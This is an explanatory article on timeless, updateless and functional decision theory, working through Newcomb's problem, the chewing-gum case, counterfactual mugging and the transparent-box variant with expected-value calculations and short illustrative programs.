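# Updateless and timeless decision theory in problems with predictors

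## Newcomb's problem and the two classical answers

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is uncertain of their consequences. In most textbook cases, nothing in the agent's surroundings depends on a forecast of what the agent will do. For example, a walker's decision about whether to take an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are proposals for problems in which a predictor, which may be a being or a program, forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. Wei Dai published UDT on the online forum LessWrong in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote up TDT in 2010. An agent that follows either theory chooses as if it were fixing the output of its own reasoning wherever that reasoning runs or a predictor forecasts it.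 The two theories differ on what the agent should do with information it has already received. Both grew out of dissatisfaction with two older theories, which give different answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### The puzzle

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with a stated error rate. An agent faces a clear box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast this choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. The contents can no longer change. Her past forecasts in such cases were right 99 per cent of the time. The agent knows all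 of this.

| | She forecast one box | She forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's original version, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if she expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky (2010) drops this clause in *Timeless Decision Theory* because it makes the payoff also depend on how the agent reaches its choice, and he wants a problem in which only the choice matters.

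### One formula, two readings

Both classical answers use the same formula. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and here one dollar counts as one unit. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

where a is the action and the sum runs over the outcomes o. The dispute is about the word "if", a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the starting point of the whole subject.

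Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) take it to mean ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a), which is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. They choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. For an agent that takes one box, the chance of a full box is 0.99; for an agent that takes two, it is 0.01. So:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

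two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The evidential agent takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) object that a conditional probability measures evidence, and that evidence can run where no influence does. They replace P(o | a) by the probability that o would come about if the agent were to do a. One common notation writes this as P(o | do(a)). To compute it, the agent sets the action to a in its model of the world, recalculates whatever the action causes, and leaves everything else as it was. The contents of the opaque box belong to "everything else". Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full, whatever that may be:

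one box: p × $1,000,000

two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only one for every value of p, so the causal agent takes both. Two-boxing is said to *dominate* because it pays more in each column of the table. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she leaves the opaque box empty, and the causal agent typically gets $1,000.

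Neither side has persuaded the other. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, argues for two-boxing with an example. Suppose a friend helped fill the boxes and can signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. You therefore know her advice before she gives it, and it seems perverse to act against the advice of someone who wishes you well and has all the facts.

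One-boxers defend their choice by pointing out that they end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor pays people for being irrational, and that the one-boxers' million was already in the box when they chose. Yudkowsky rejects this reply. A predictor who rewarded people for reasoning badly would prove nothing, but Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning, and the causal agent knows this in advance.

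Causal decision theorists can also concede that it may well be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes her prediction, while maintaining that it is irrational to one-box when the time comes to choose. On this view, "what sort of agent should I be?" and "what should I do now?" can have different answers. Much of the later work on TDT and UDT is an attempt to make the two answers agree.

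### The chewing-gum case

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, anyone impressed by the million dollars could adopt EDT and stop. The trouble is a family of medical cases, of which Yudkowsky offers this one. A study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10 per cent of people who do not. A second study then traces the difference to a gene, CGTA, which causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum. Sorted by gene, the death rates look quite different:

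| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Has CGTA | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks CGTA | 8% | 11% |

Chewing protects people in both rows. (The two invented studies are slightly inconsistent, since no mixture of 89 and 8 makes 90, but this does not affect the argument.) Suppose that 95 per cent of chewers and 5 per cent of abstainers carry the gene. Then the probability of death is about 85 per cent conditional on chewing and about 15 per cent conditional on abstaining. An agent that chooses whichever action would be better news will therefore abstain. The causal agent chews, because abstaining cannot remove the gene and only raises the agent's own risk, by ten percentage points for a carrier and by three for anyone else.

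Most people side with the causal agent here, and many philosophers take cases of this kind as sufficient reason to reject EDT. Its defenders respond with the "tickle defence". A person with the gene will presumably notice the craving for gum, and once she has taken the craving into account, chewing gives her no further evidence about her genes. An evidential agent would then chew. But those who propose the defence generally think it also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If so, EDT loses its main attraction for anyone who wanted the million.

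So it is natural to want a theory on which an agent takes one box and also chews gum. Causal theorists have tended to think this incoherent, because in both cases something in the past fixes the large stake before the agent decides whether to take a small, certain gain. Yudkowsky's argument that the cases differ turns on precommitment. Before the predictor makes her forecast, a causal agent would accept a binding resolution to take one box, since the resolution causes the predictor to fill the box. The same agent would decline a binding resolution to avoid gum, since no resolution affects a gene. The cases therefore differ by the causal theorist's own standards. A causal theorist can grant this and still deny that it matters once the boxes are full, because a resolution made in advance has effects that a later choice lacks.

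Nozick later suggested that people weigh both causal and evidential expected utility, and take one box because the evidential stake is so large. Yudkowsky tested this suggestion with a case called "Newcomb's Soda", in which subjects unknowingly drink one of two sodas. One gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns them $1,000,000 after the study; the other gives them a desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla receives $1,000. For each flavour, 90 per cent of the people who choose it drank the matching soda. The evidential expected payoffs are $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla, the same as for one box and two boxes in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. Vanilla, like taking both boxes, has a causal advantage of $1,000. Any fixed weighting that favours one box must therefore also favour chocolate.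 Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not met them before. Three took one box, and all three settled on vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. He admits that four friends are not a survey, but their answers suggest that some people find this combination natural, and neither classical theory nor a fixed mixture of the two recommends it.

### Updating, policies and the view from before

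A coin example introduces the other ideas needed to compare TDT with UDT. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and must then name a side. It wins $10 for correctly saying "heads", $4 for correctly saying "tails", and nothing for a wrong answer.

When the agent sees that the coin landed heads, its probability for heads rises from one half to one. *Updating* means replacing prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. A theory is *updateful* if its followers update before comparing actions. The standard forms of EDT and CDT are both updateful.

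A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. There are four policies here, and each has an *ex ante* value, its expected payoff as judged before the agent sees anything:

| Policy | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| Say "heads" whatever the coin shows | $5 |
| Say "tails" whatever the coin shows | $2 |
| Name the side that is up | $7 |
| Name the side that is down | $0 |

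An updateful agent doesn't need this table. On seeing heads it compares $10 with nothing, and on seeing tails it compares $4 with nothing. Together, its two choices make up the third policy, which is also the best one ex ante. The two approaches agree because the ex ante value is half the payoff on heads plus half the payoff on tails, and each payoff depends only on the agent's choice in that case. The best choice in each case therefore gives the best total.

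With a predictor, the updateful choice can differ from the ex ante best policy. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong pays the $10 on heads only if she expects that the agent would have said "heads" on tails too. Naming the side that is up is now worth $2 ex ante, while always saying "heads" is still worth $5. But once the agent has seen tails, it gets $4 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". The updateful agent therefore says "tails", while an agent that follows the ex ante best policy says "heads" and gives up the $4, even though it can no longer win the $10.

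This conflict does not arise in Newcomb's problem as posed above, because the agent sees nothing that bears on the forecast, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. The conflict arises when the agent can look inside the opaque box or learns how a coin fell before choosing.

### How the predictor knows

The problem does not specify how the predictor achieves a 99 per cent success rate. She might simulate the agent by running a copy that receives the same description of the boxes and goes through the same steps. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the copy to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they carry out the same sum, even though neither affects the other. If the copy is detailed enough, an agent in front of the boxes may be unable to tell whether it is the original or the copy.

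The predictor might instead reason about the agent's program without running it. If she knows that the agent follows CDT, she can go through the dominance argument herself and conclude that the agent will take both boxes. Her forecast still depends on the result of the agent's reasoning, which she has worked out by a shorter route. This method also allows for an agent that can reason about the predictor in turn.

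The predictor might instead rely on statistics about similar people. Perhaps 99 per cent of the people from one town take one box and 99 per cent of those from another take two, and she asks only where the agent grew up. Her forecasts could be just as accurate, but the agent's deliberation would play no part in them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a merely statistical correlation like this gives an agent no reason to act on it. By that standard, an agent who knew that the forecast rested only on its hometown would have the same reason to take both boxes as to chew the gum. An evidential agent that did not know its own hometown would still take one box. The line between merely statistical correlations and those that depend on the agent's reasoning is not always sharp. If people from the first town take one box because they reason in a certain way, and the agent reasons that way too, then the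 statistics indirectly reflect the agent's kind of reasoning.

### How the theories arose

According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick learned of Newcomb's puzzle from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called the most consequential he had attended. In his 1969 article, Nozick favored taking two boxes, with some unease, and asked one-boxers to explain how the boxes differ from the medical cases. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished causal from evidential expected utility, and for decades most of the debate was between those two.

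Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* calls the period up to 2006 "the bad old days". Gary Drescher, who came up with the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, published the book *Good and Real* in May 2006. On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks the agent for money after the agent has lost a coin toss. Dai's post "Towards a New Decision Theory", published on 13 August 2009, described what is now called UDT but did not use the name. In February 2010 Dai revised the proposal so that the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT also appeared in 2010.

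In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT). They called it entirely new, but listed Drescher's book, Dai's post and Yudkowsky's 2010 paper among several earlier works with similar ideas. An agent following FDT chooses the best output for its decision function, counting the effects of that output wherever someone computes or predicts the function. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a form of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies, but the paper's equations describe a choice among single actions.

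## How timeless and updateless decision theory each reach a choice

When the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time, a timeless agent and an updateless agent both take only the opaque box and value that choice at $990,000. The timeless agent represents the problem as a causal diagram that includes its own reasoning, while the updateless agent represents the world as a computer program that runs the agent's code. The theories also differ in one step, which concerns how they treat information already received, but this makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

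### Two calculators

Yudkowsky builds TDT on causal diagrams, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. If two variables are correlated, the diagram must show either that one influences the other or that something else influences both. If the correlation comes only from shared causes, someone who knows the values of all those causes should learn nothing about one variable from the other. Statisticians say the shared causes "screen off" the two variables from each other.

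His example is a pair of calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both will compute 678 × 987 at the same moment, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor, so she knows that they work and that both will do this multiplication. She has not calculated the answer, but a trustworthy source has told her that it is either 669186 or 669168. She gives each number a probability of one half on each display, and she is confident that the displays will match.

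Even after the observer has inspected everything physical about the calculators, her uncertainties about their displays remain correlated. If the machines were about to roll dice instead, then after a full inspection, learning one result would not help her predict the other. She should refuse to pay even ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. Yet a diagram containing only the machines' physical states makes the displays independent, which gives this combination a probability of one quarter and the ticket a value of $25. She should gladly pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168, since exactly one of these will happen. Under the physical diagram, that ticket would be worth only about $1.58.

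Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but an observer can learn its value from a physical process, such as one of the displays or a calculation on paper, and then infer what every other working calculator will show. The node represents logical uncertainty, not a physical cause of the displays. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that follows from what the observer knows but that she has not worked out. Someone who saw every consequence of her beliefs at once would not need the node.

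He also distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its result depends on its inputs. Calculating 678 × 987 is a computation because the inputs are fixed, so it has the same result wherever anyone carries it out.

### The timeless agent's own decision

The second step in TDT is to treat the agent's decision as the result of a computation too. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, so experimenters can copy it exactly. They copy him at 7 a.m. and take the copy through the whole experiment, including a recorded announcement that the opaque box is already full or empty. They then fill the real box if and only if the copy took one box. The original Andy hears the same recording and chooses at 8 a.m.

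Andy and his copy are now like the two calculators. An observer who knew every detail of Andy's state at 7 a.m., but could not compute the decision that follows from it, could still learn about one choice from the other. The diagram therefore needs a node for the result of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to Andy's choice and to the copy's. Another arrow runs from the copy's choice to the contents of the box. An observer who thinks Andy is 60 per cent likely to take one box should also think the box is 60 per cent likely to be full.

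Yudkowsky disagrees with CDT because he thinks Andy should use the same diagram when he thinks about himself. He imagines a causal theorist, Bob, who has watched a thousand games. Whenever Bob sees a player take one box, he correctly infers that the box is full. But when his own turn comes, Bob cuts his action off from its causes and treats the contents of the box as independent of it. He therefore imagines a world in which one computation has two different results, as if 678 × 987 were 669186 in Mongolia and 669168 on Neptune.

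A timeless agent's procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a diagram with a node for the result of the computation that the agent is now carrying out, and arrows from it to everything that runs or predicts that computation.
2. Fix the variables that the agent has observed at their observed values, and recalculate the other probabilities.
3. For each option, set the node to that option, recalculate whatever lies downstream, and work out the expected utility.
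4. Choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Newcomb's problem requires nothing at step 2. At step 3, setting the node to "one box" gives the opaque box a 99 per cent chance of being full, and setting it to "two boxes" gives it a 1 per cent chance. The evidential agent uses the same probabilities, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

Yudkowsky's statement of the procedure is essentially steps 3 and 4 and does not mention observations. Step 2 is the usual way to take in evidence with this kind of diagram, and if TDT includes it, TDT is updateful.

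A predictor might instead find a shortcut to Andy's decision, as the young Gauss is said to have done when he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own reasoning, one node can represent both computations. If it is only 99 per cent reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and assigns it that probability. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". Causal diagrams suit chains of causes, in which knowing the first link usually leaves the last uncertain. But someone following a chain of proofs can be sure of the last statement if they know the first is true and see that each implies the next.

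The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but chews gum in the chewing-gum case. Yudkowsky supposes that carriers of the harmful gene decide by one computation and everyone else by another. The gene determines which computation a person carries out but does not influence the result of either. So when the agent sets its own node to "avoid gum", its probability of carrying the gene does not change. It must also imagine that everyone who decides by the same computation avoids gum, so avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene. Abstaining would then only raise the agent's own risk.

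### How far the 2010 paper goes

Yudkowsky gives expected-utility formulas for EDT and CDT but describes TDT only in words. He postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to *ratifiability*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice should still look best to an agent who knows it is about to make it, but the paper never supplies those steps. He also does not specify how to assign initial probabilities to the results of computations, and suggests asking a human mathematician for now. The paper therefore provides a way to draw decision problems and an informal rule for using the drawings, but no algorithm that a programmer could implement.

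Setting the node to each option in turn also raises a difficulty. Andy's computation has only one result, so at least one of the worlds he compares is logically impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that a timeless agent does not yet know which world is impossible, whereas Bob could see the inconsistency in his own picture while drawing it.

Causal theorists understand the question of what would have happened differently, and Yudkowsky gives their reply himself. Suppose an outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressed the one-box button for Bob. Bob would get nothing, as he expected, and a causal theorist can say that this is the proper test of what taking one box would cause. No experiment can settle which test is right, because an agent sees only the results of the choice it makes, and the theories differ on what would have followed from the choices it does not make.

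Yudkowsky still counts it in TDT's favour that a timeless agent can try the other option once, out of curiosity, and get the result it predicted. A causal agent's expectations can also cost it money. Suppose the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob takes this as the probability that it is full now. He should then prefer a third button that takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the box is full, with a payout of $500 if it is. By his reckoning, the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the predictor expected him to take both boxes, so the box is empty and he loses the $100. Bob can avoid the loss by predicting his own choice and inferring that the box is empty. He still takes both boxes, so the argument shows that a causal agent has to predict itself, but it does not change the case for two-boxing.

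### The world as a program

Dai (2009) combined ideas from the LessWrong forum with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, while TDT was still unpublished. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code, S, and a data string, X, containing all its memories and sensory input. It must return an output string, Y. Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other string, Z.

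Some consequences of choosing Y are easy to trace, because any program that runs S on input X as a subroutine will receive Y. Others depend on logic. A program that never runs S might contain different code that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. The choice of Y also determines what that code returns.

The physical world enters as one more program, with S somewhere inside it. Since the agent may not know which program describes its world, Dai gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over their combined execution histories, E1, E2, E3 and so on. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, this reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each history. A component that he calls a "mathematical intuition" then estimates, for every possible output Y, how likely the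 various histories are if S(X) = Y. The agent returns the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

where the sum runs over the possible combinations of histories and P_Y is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to each combination on the supposition that S returns Y.

Dai does not work through Newcomb's problem in the post, but it fits his scheme easily. Let X be the agent's information as it stands before the boxes. A program for the version with a 99 per cent reliable predictor might look like this:

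```
if predictor_is_right:
    forecast = S(X)
else:
    forecast = the option that S(X) is not
box = 1000000 if forecast == "one box" else 0
if S(X) == "one box":
    payoff = box
else:
    payoff = box + 1000
```

The agent gives a weight of 0.99 to the program in which the predictor is right, P1, and 0.01 to the program in which she is wrong, P2. It then compares its two possible outputs:

| | P1: forecast right (0.99) | P2: forecast wrong (0.01) | Expected payoff |
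|---|---|---|---|
| S(X) = "one box" | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| S(X) = "two boxes" | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

S(X) appears in the program both where the predictor makes her forecast and where the agent makes its choice. The agent cannot change its choice without also changing the forecast, so it returns "one box". It barely needs the mathematical intuition here because the predictor runs S itself. If she used another method, the agent would have to estimate how closely her results follow its own output.

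### What an updateless agent does with an observation

In this procedure, the agent uses X to identify which calls to S it is now answering. It searches its world-programs for places where S runs on X, or where something logically connected to that output occurs, and works out what effect each possible answer would have there. It never changes the probability of a world-program because of what it has seen.

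Dai uses an urn to show that an agent that chooses this way still takes evidence into account. The urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. After the draw, the agent's score changes by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Certainty in the right colour leaves the score unchanged, and a probability of one half lowers it by one point. The agent wants the highest average total over all 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the balls can come out.

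For the first draw, its input is an empty history, and every order includes a call to S with that input. The first ball is red in half of the orders. If the agent answers q, the average contribution to its score is

½ log q + ½ log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = ½. In general, a log q + b log(1 − q) reaches its maximum at q = a/(a + b).

Now suppose that the first ball was red. Of the 3,628,800 orders, 1,814,400 begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of these and white in the other 1,008,000. The orders that begin with a white ball never run S on the history "red", so the answer to that input makes no difference to their scores. Added up over *all* the orders, the total score is

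806,400 log q + 1,008,000 log(1 − q) + a constant

and the best answer is q = 806,400/1,814,400 = 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on the first ball would also say 4/9, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. She would get there by striking out the orders that begin with white and rescaling the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. The updateless agent leaves those orders in the sum, where they contribute only a constant. Dai's sample run shows the same sequence: 0.5, then 0.444 after one red ball and 0.375 after two.

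The match depends on the white-first orders having no connection with the agent's answer to "red". A predictor can create one. Suppose that, whenever the first ball is white, a predictor works out what the agent *would* have said after a red ball, scores that number against the second ball, and adds the result to the agent's total. In these orders, five of the nine remaining balls are red. The part of the average score that depends on q is now half of

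(4/9) log q + (5/9) log(1 − q) + (5/9) log q + (4/9) log(1 − q)

and the two sets of orders balance, so the best answer is q = ½. The updateless agent says ½ on seeing a red ball. An agent that updates has struck out the white-first orders and still says 4/9, although everyone can see that ½ does better on average over all the orders. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging contains a call of the same sort.

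### The step that differs

| | TDT | UDT, first version |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | The result of its decision computation | The output of S on input X |
| **What it does with the observation** | **Conditions its probabilities on it** | **Uses it to find the relevant calls to S, and keeps its prior probabilities** |
| How it evaluates an option | Sets the node and recalculates what lies downstream | Estimates the histories of the world-programs if S(X) were that option |
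| What it returns | The option with the highest expected utility | The option with the highest expected utility |

With C for the timeless agent's decision computation, x for the observation and a for an option, the two rules are:

TDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(C = a), x)

UDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | S(x) = a)

The TDT line is a reconstruction because the 2010 paper gives no formula for it. The important difference is that TDT's rule conditions on x separately, while UDT's uses x only as the input to S. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong wiki entry last edited in January 2025, describes the first version of UDT as EDT's rule without the observations. Dai later had the agent choose whole policies, which fixes a fault in how it coordinates with itself.

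The "do" in the TDT line marks a smaller difference between the two theories. A timeless agent intervenes on a diagram, as a causal agent does. An updateless agent supposes that S(x) = a and asks what would then be likely, which is closer to EDT. In Newcomb's problem both methods link the forecast to the choice, so they give the same figures.

### Where functional decision theory belongs

FDT keeps TDT's diagram and handles observations as UDT does. The agent chooses the best output for its decision function, and Yudkowsky and Soares write this rule as

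FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is its observation and V is the value of the outcome. FDT appears on both sides because the agent's model of the world has to include a variable for the output of the agent's own procedure. This is not circular. The agent needs a name for that variable and does not need to know its value beforehand, and a standard theorem in the theory of computation shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

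In FDT, the observation x only helps to identify the variable the agent sets, which is the output of its function on x. If the agent sees y instead, it sets the function's output on y and evaluates the result from the same prior beliefs. A causal agent that sees y conditions its beliefs on y. FDT therefore agrees with UDT, and differs from TDT, in not updating on the observation.

The arrows in G stand for what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*, which holds between two systems when both compute the same function. It includes ordinary causation, so if a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

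In Newcomb's problem the agent again compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an objection: an agent that knows it follows FDT can be almost certain that it will take one box, and hence 99 per cent certain that the opaque box is full, so why doesn't it now take both? They reply that this confidence depends on the agent's decision function returning "one box". To consider taking both boxes, the agent has to imagine the function returning "two boxes", and in that scenario the predictor would almost certainly have left the opaque box empty.

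### Six theories in one table

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort decision theories by how the agent connects its choice with the rest of the world and whether it conditions on what it has observed. Their diagrams have separate nodes for an agent's action and its policy, which they call its *decision rule*. A predictor's forecast depends on the decision rule.

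| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT: condition on the action and the observation | CDT: set the action, condition on the observation | "Updateful FDT": as CDT, but in a logical-causal model |
| Updateless | Updateless EDT: condition on the decision rule | Updateless CDT: set the decision rule | FDT: as updateless CDT, but in a logical-causal model |

Arrows in a causal model represent physical influence. A logical-causal model also allows arrows from a piece of source code, considered as an abstract object, to every machine that runs it.

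CDT is the only one of the six on which the agent takes both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Updateless CDT recommends one box because the agent's decision rule is a physical cause of the forecast, and setting the rule therefore changes what the predictor expects. (When the agent can see into both boxes, all three updateful theories favour taking both and all three updateless theories favour taking one.)

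The causal and functional columns differ in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where two agents with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent following either causal theory defects, because a physical change to its own rule would not change its twin's. An agent following any of the other four theories cooperates. Giving up updating is therefore not enough to make a causal agent cooperate with its twin, because it must also treat the twin's rule as depending on its own.

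MacDermott and colleagues simplify FDT slightly for the table by having the agent select the whole decision rule rather than just an action for the current observation. They recognise that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they group it with FDT because the two theories seem to involve the same notion of dependence, as far as theories without full formal definitions can be compared.

To their knowledge, updateful FDT had not appeared in the literature before, though they see some resemblance to a 2012 proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. They do not discuss TDT, which arguably belongs in that cell. The timeless agent described above uses a logical-causal model, in which arrows run from a node for the result of its computation to every copy and prediction, and it is updateful because it conditions on what it has seen.

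There are two reasons to doubt that updateful FDT matches timeless decision theory exactly. First, an agent using updateful FDT sets its action, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow between rule and action so that the choice of action has logical consequences for the rule. A timeless agent sets the computation's node directly. This is probably only a difference in representation, since they find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observation would choose differently by selecting its rule instead of its action. Second, the 2010 paper never formally specifies how observations enter. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have a stronger claim to novelty for the formula than for the idea behind it.

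### The missing theory of logical counterfactuals

TDT, UDT and FDT all require the agent to answer questions such as "What would the predictor have forecast if this computation had returned 'two boxes'?" If the computation actually returns "one box", the question's premise is logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a *counterpossible*. Classical logic can't settle the question, because everything follows from a contradiction, including both "the box would have been empty" and "the box would have been full". Conditional probability also fails once the agent is certain of its own output, because conditioning on any other output means dividing by zero.

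Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent cannot avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. The predictor examined the function the agent actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved like the different one, which is the same supposition it was trying to avoid.

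So far, each theory takes as given what depends on the agent's decision. In TDT, whoever draws the diagram decides where the arrows go. In UDT, the mathematical intuition supplies the dependencies. Dai lists as open problems how to handle mathematical uncertainty and how to translate a person's preferences about the world into preferences about programs. In FDT, the graph G is an input, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

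MacDermott and colleagues ask how an agent could learn what each theory requires it to know. An evidential agent can watch similar agents facing the same problem and record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. For CDT, an experimenter can assign actions to such agents at random, if the predictor could not foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, the experimenter can assign decision rules at random. The equivalent experiment for FDT would be to make a piece of source code compile differently everywhere at once and observe the results, which nobody can do. They conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent following FDT could find out what it needs to know, and that updateful FDT has the same problem.

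Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. People also notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account, and an agent following FDT needs only this narrower skill. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such reasoning is impossible, but it doesn't answer the objection about learning. People have workable habits for these questions, but a designer still needs a way to check an agent's answers when two sets of habits conflict.

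MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by replacing FDT with updateless EDT, which requires only observed correlations. As far as they can tell, the two theories differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as a variant of the chewing-gum case in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. That difference may be a serious drawback for anyone who turned to these theories in order to take one box and also chew the gum. *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes a remark by Soares that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs and hopes instead for an account based on conditioning on logically uncertain beliefs. The same entry says that logical uncertainty has not yet been properly formalised.

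None of this affects the $990,000 in Newcomb's problem, because the problem specifies how reliable the predictor is, and a story about copies or simulations explains why her forecast follows the agent's reasoning. But an agent that has to find this connection itself may know only that a predictor has been right 99 times in 100, and not whether she simulated those people or asked where they grew up. It then cannot tell from any of these theories where to draw the arrow.

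## Choosing when the boxes' contents are visible

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. The small box contains $1,000, and the large box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the large box alone or both boxes. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, put the million in the large box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box *on seeing it full*. If the agent sees the million, should it leave the $1,000 behind?

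Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent should take only one box even when it can see what both contain, though they acknowledge that most people favour taking both. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why it did not persuade him. He holds that taking both boxes is rational here and taking one is irrational, even though almost everyone who takes one ends up with a million.

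### The full box, before and after updating

An agent that updates on seeing the full box calculates that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. The causal agent takes both, as it would if the contents were hidden. The evidential agent now does the same, because it already knows the contents and its choice gives it no further evidence about them. Neither agent uses the predictor's 99 per cent record in its calculation.

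The predictor can do this sum too. She therefore leaves the large box empty for such agents 99 times in 100. Before anyone looks, there are four policies to compare:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, since an agent that finds an empty box because the predictor erred can still collect the $1,000. An agent that always takes both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000.

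An evidential agent expects $990,000 if the box is opaque and $11,000 if it is transparent, so it would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold if the predictor could foresee that it would wear one. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT because economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something.

In Dai's scheme, the agent's code S now receives an observation, and a program for the problem might look like this:

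```
if predictor_is_right:
    forecast = S("full")
else:
    forecast = the option that S("full") is not
if forecast == "one box":
    box = 1000000
    choice = S("full")
else:
    box = 0
    choice = S("empty")
payoff = box if choice == "one box" else box + 1000
```

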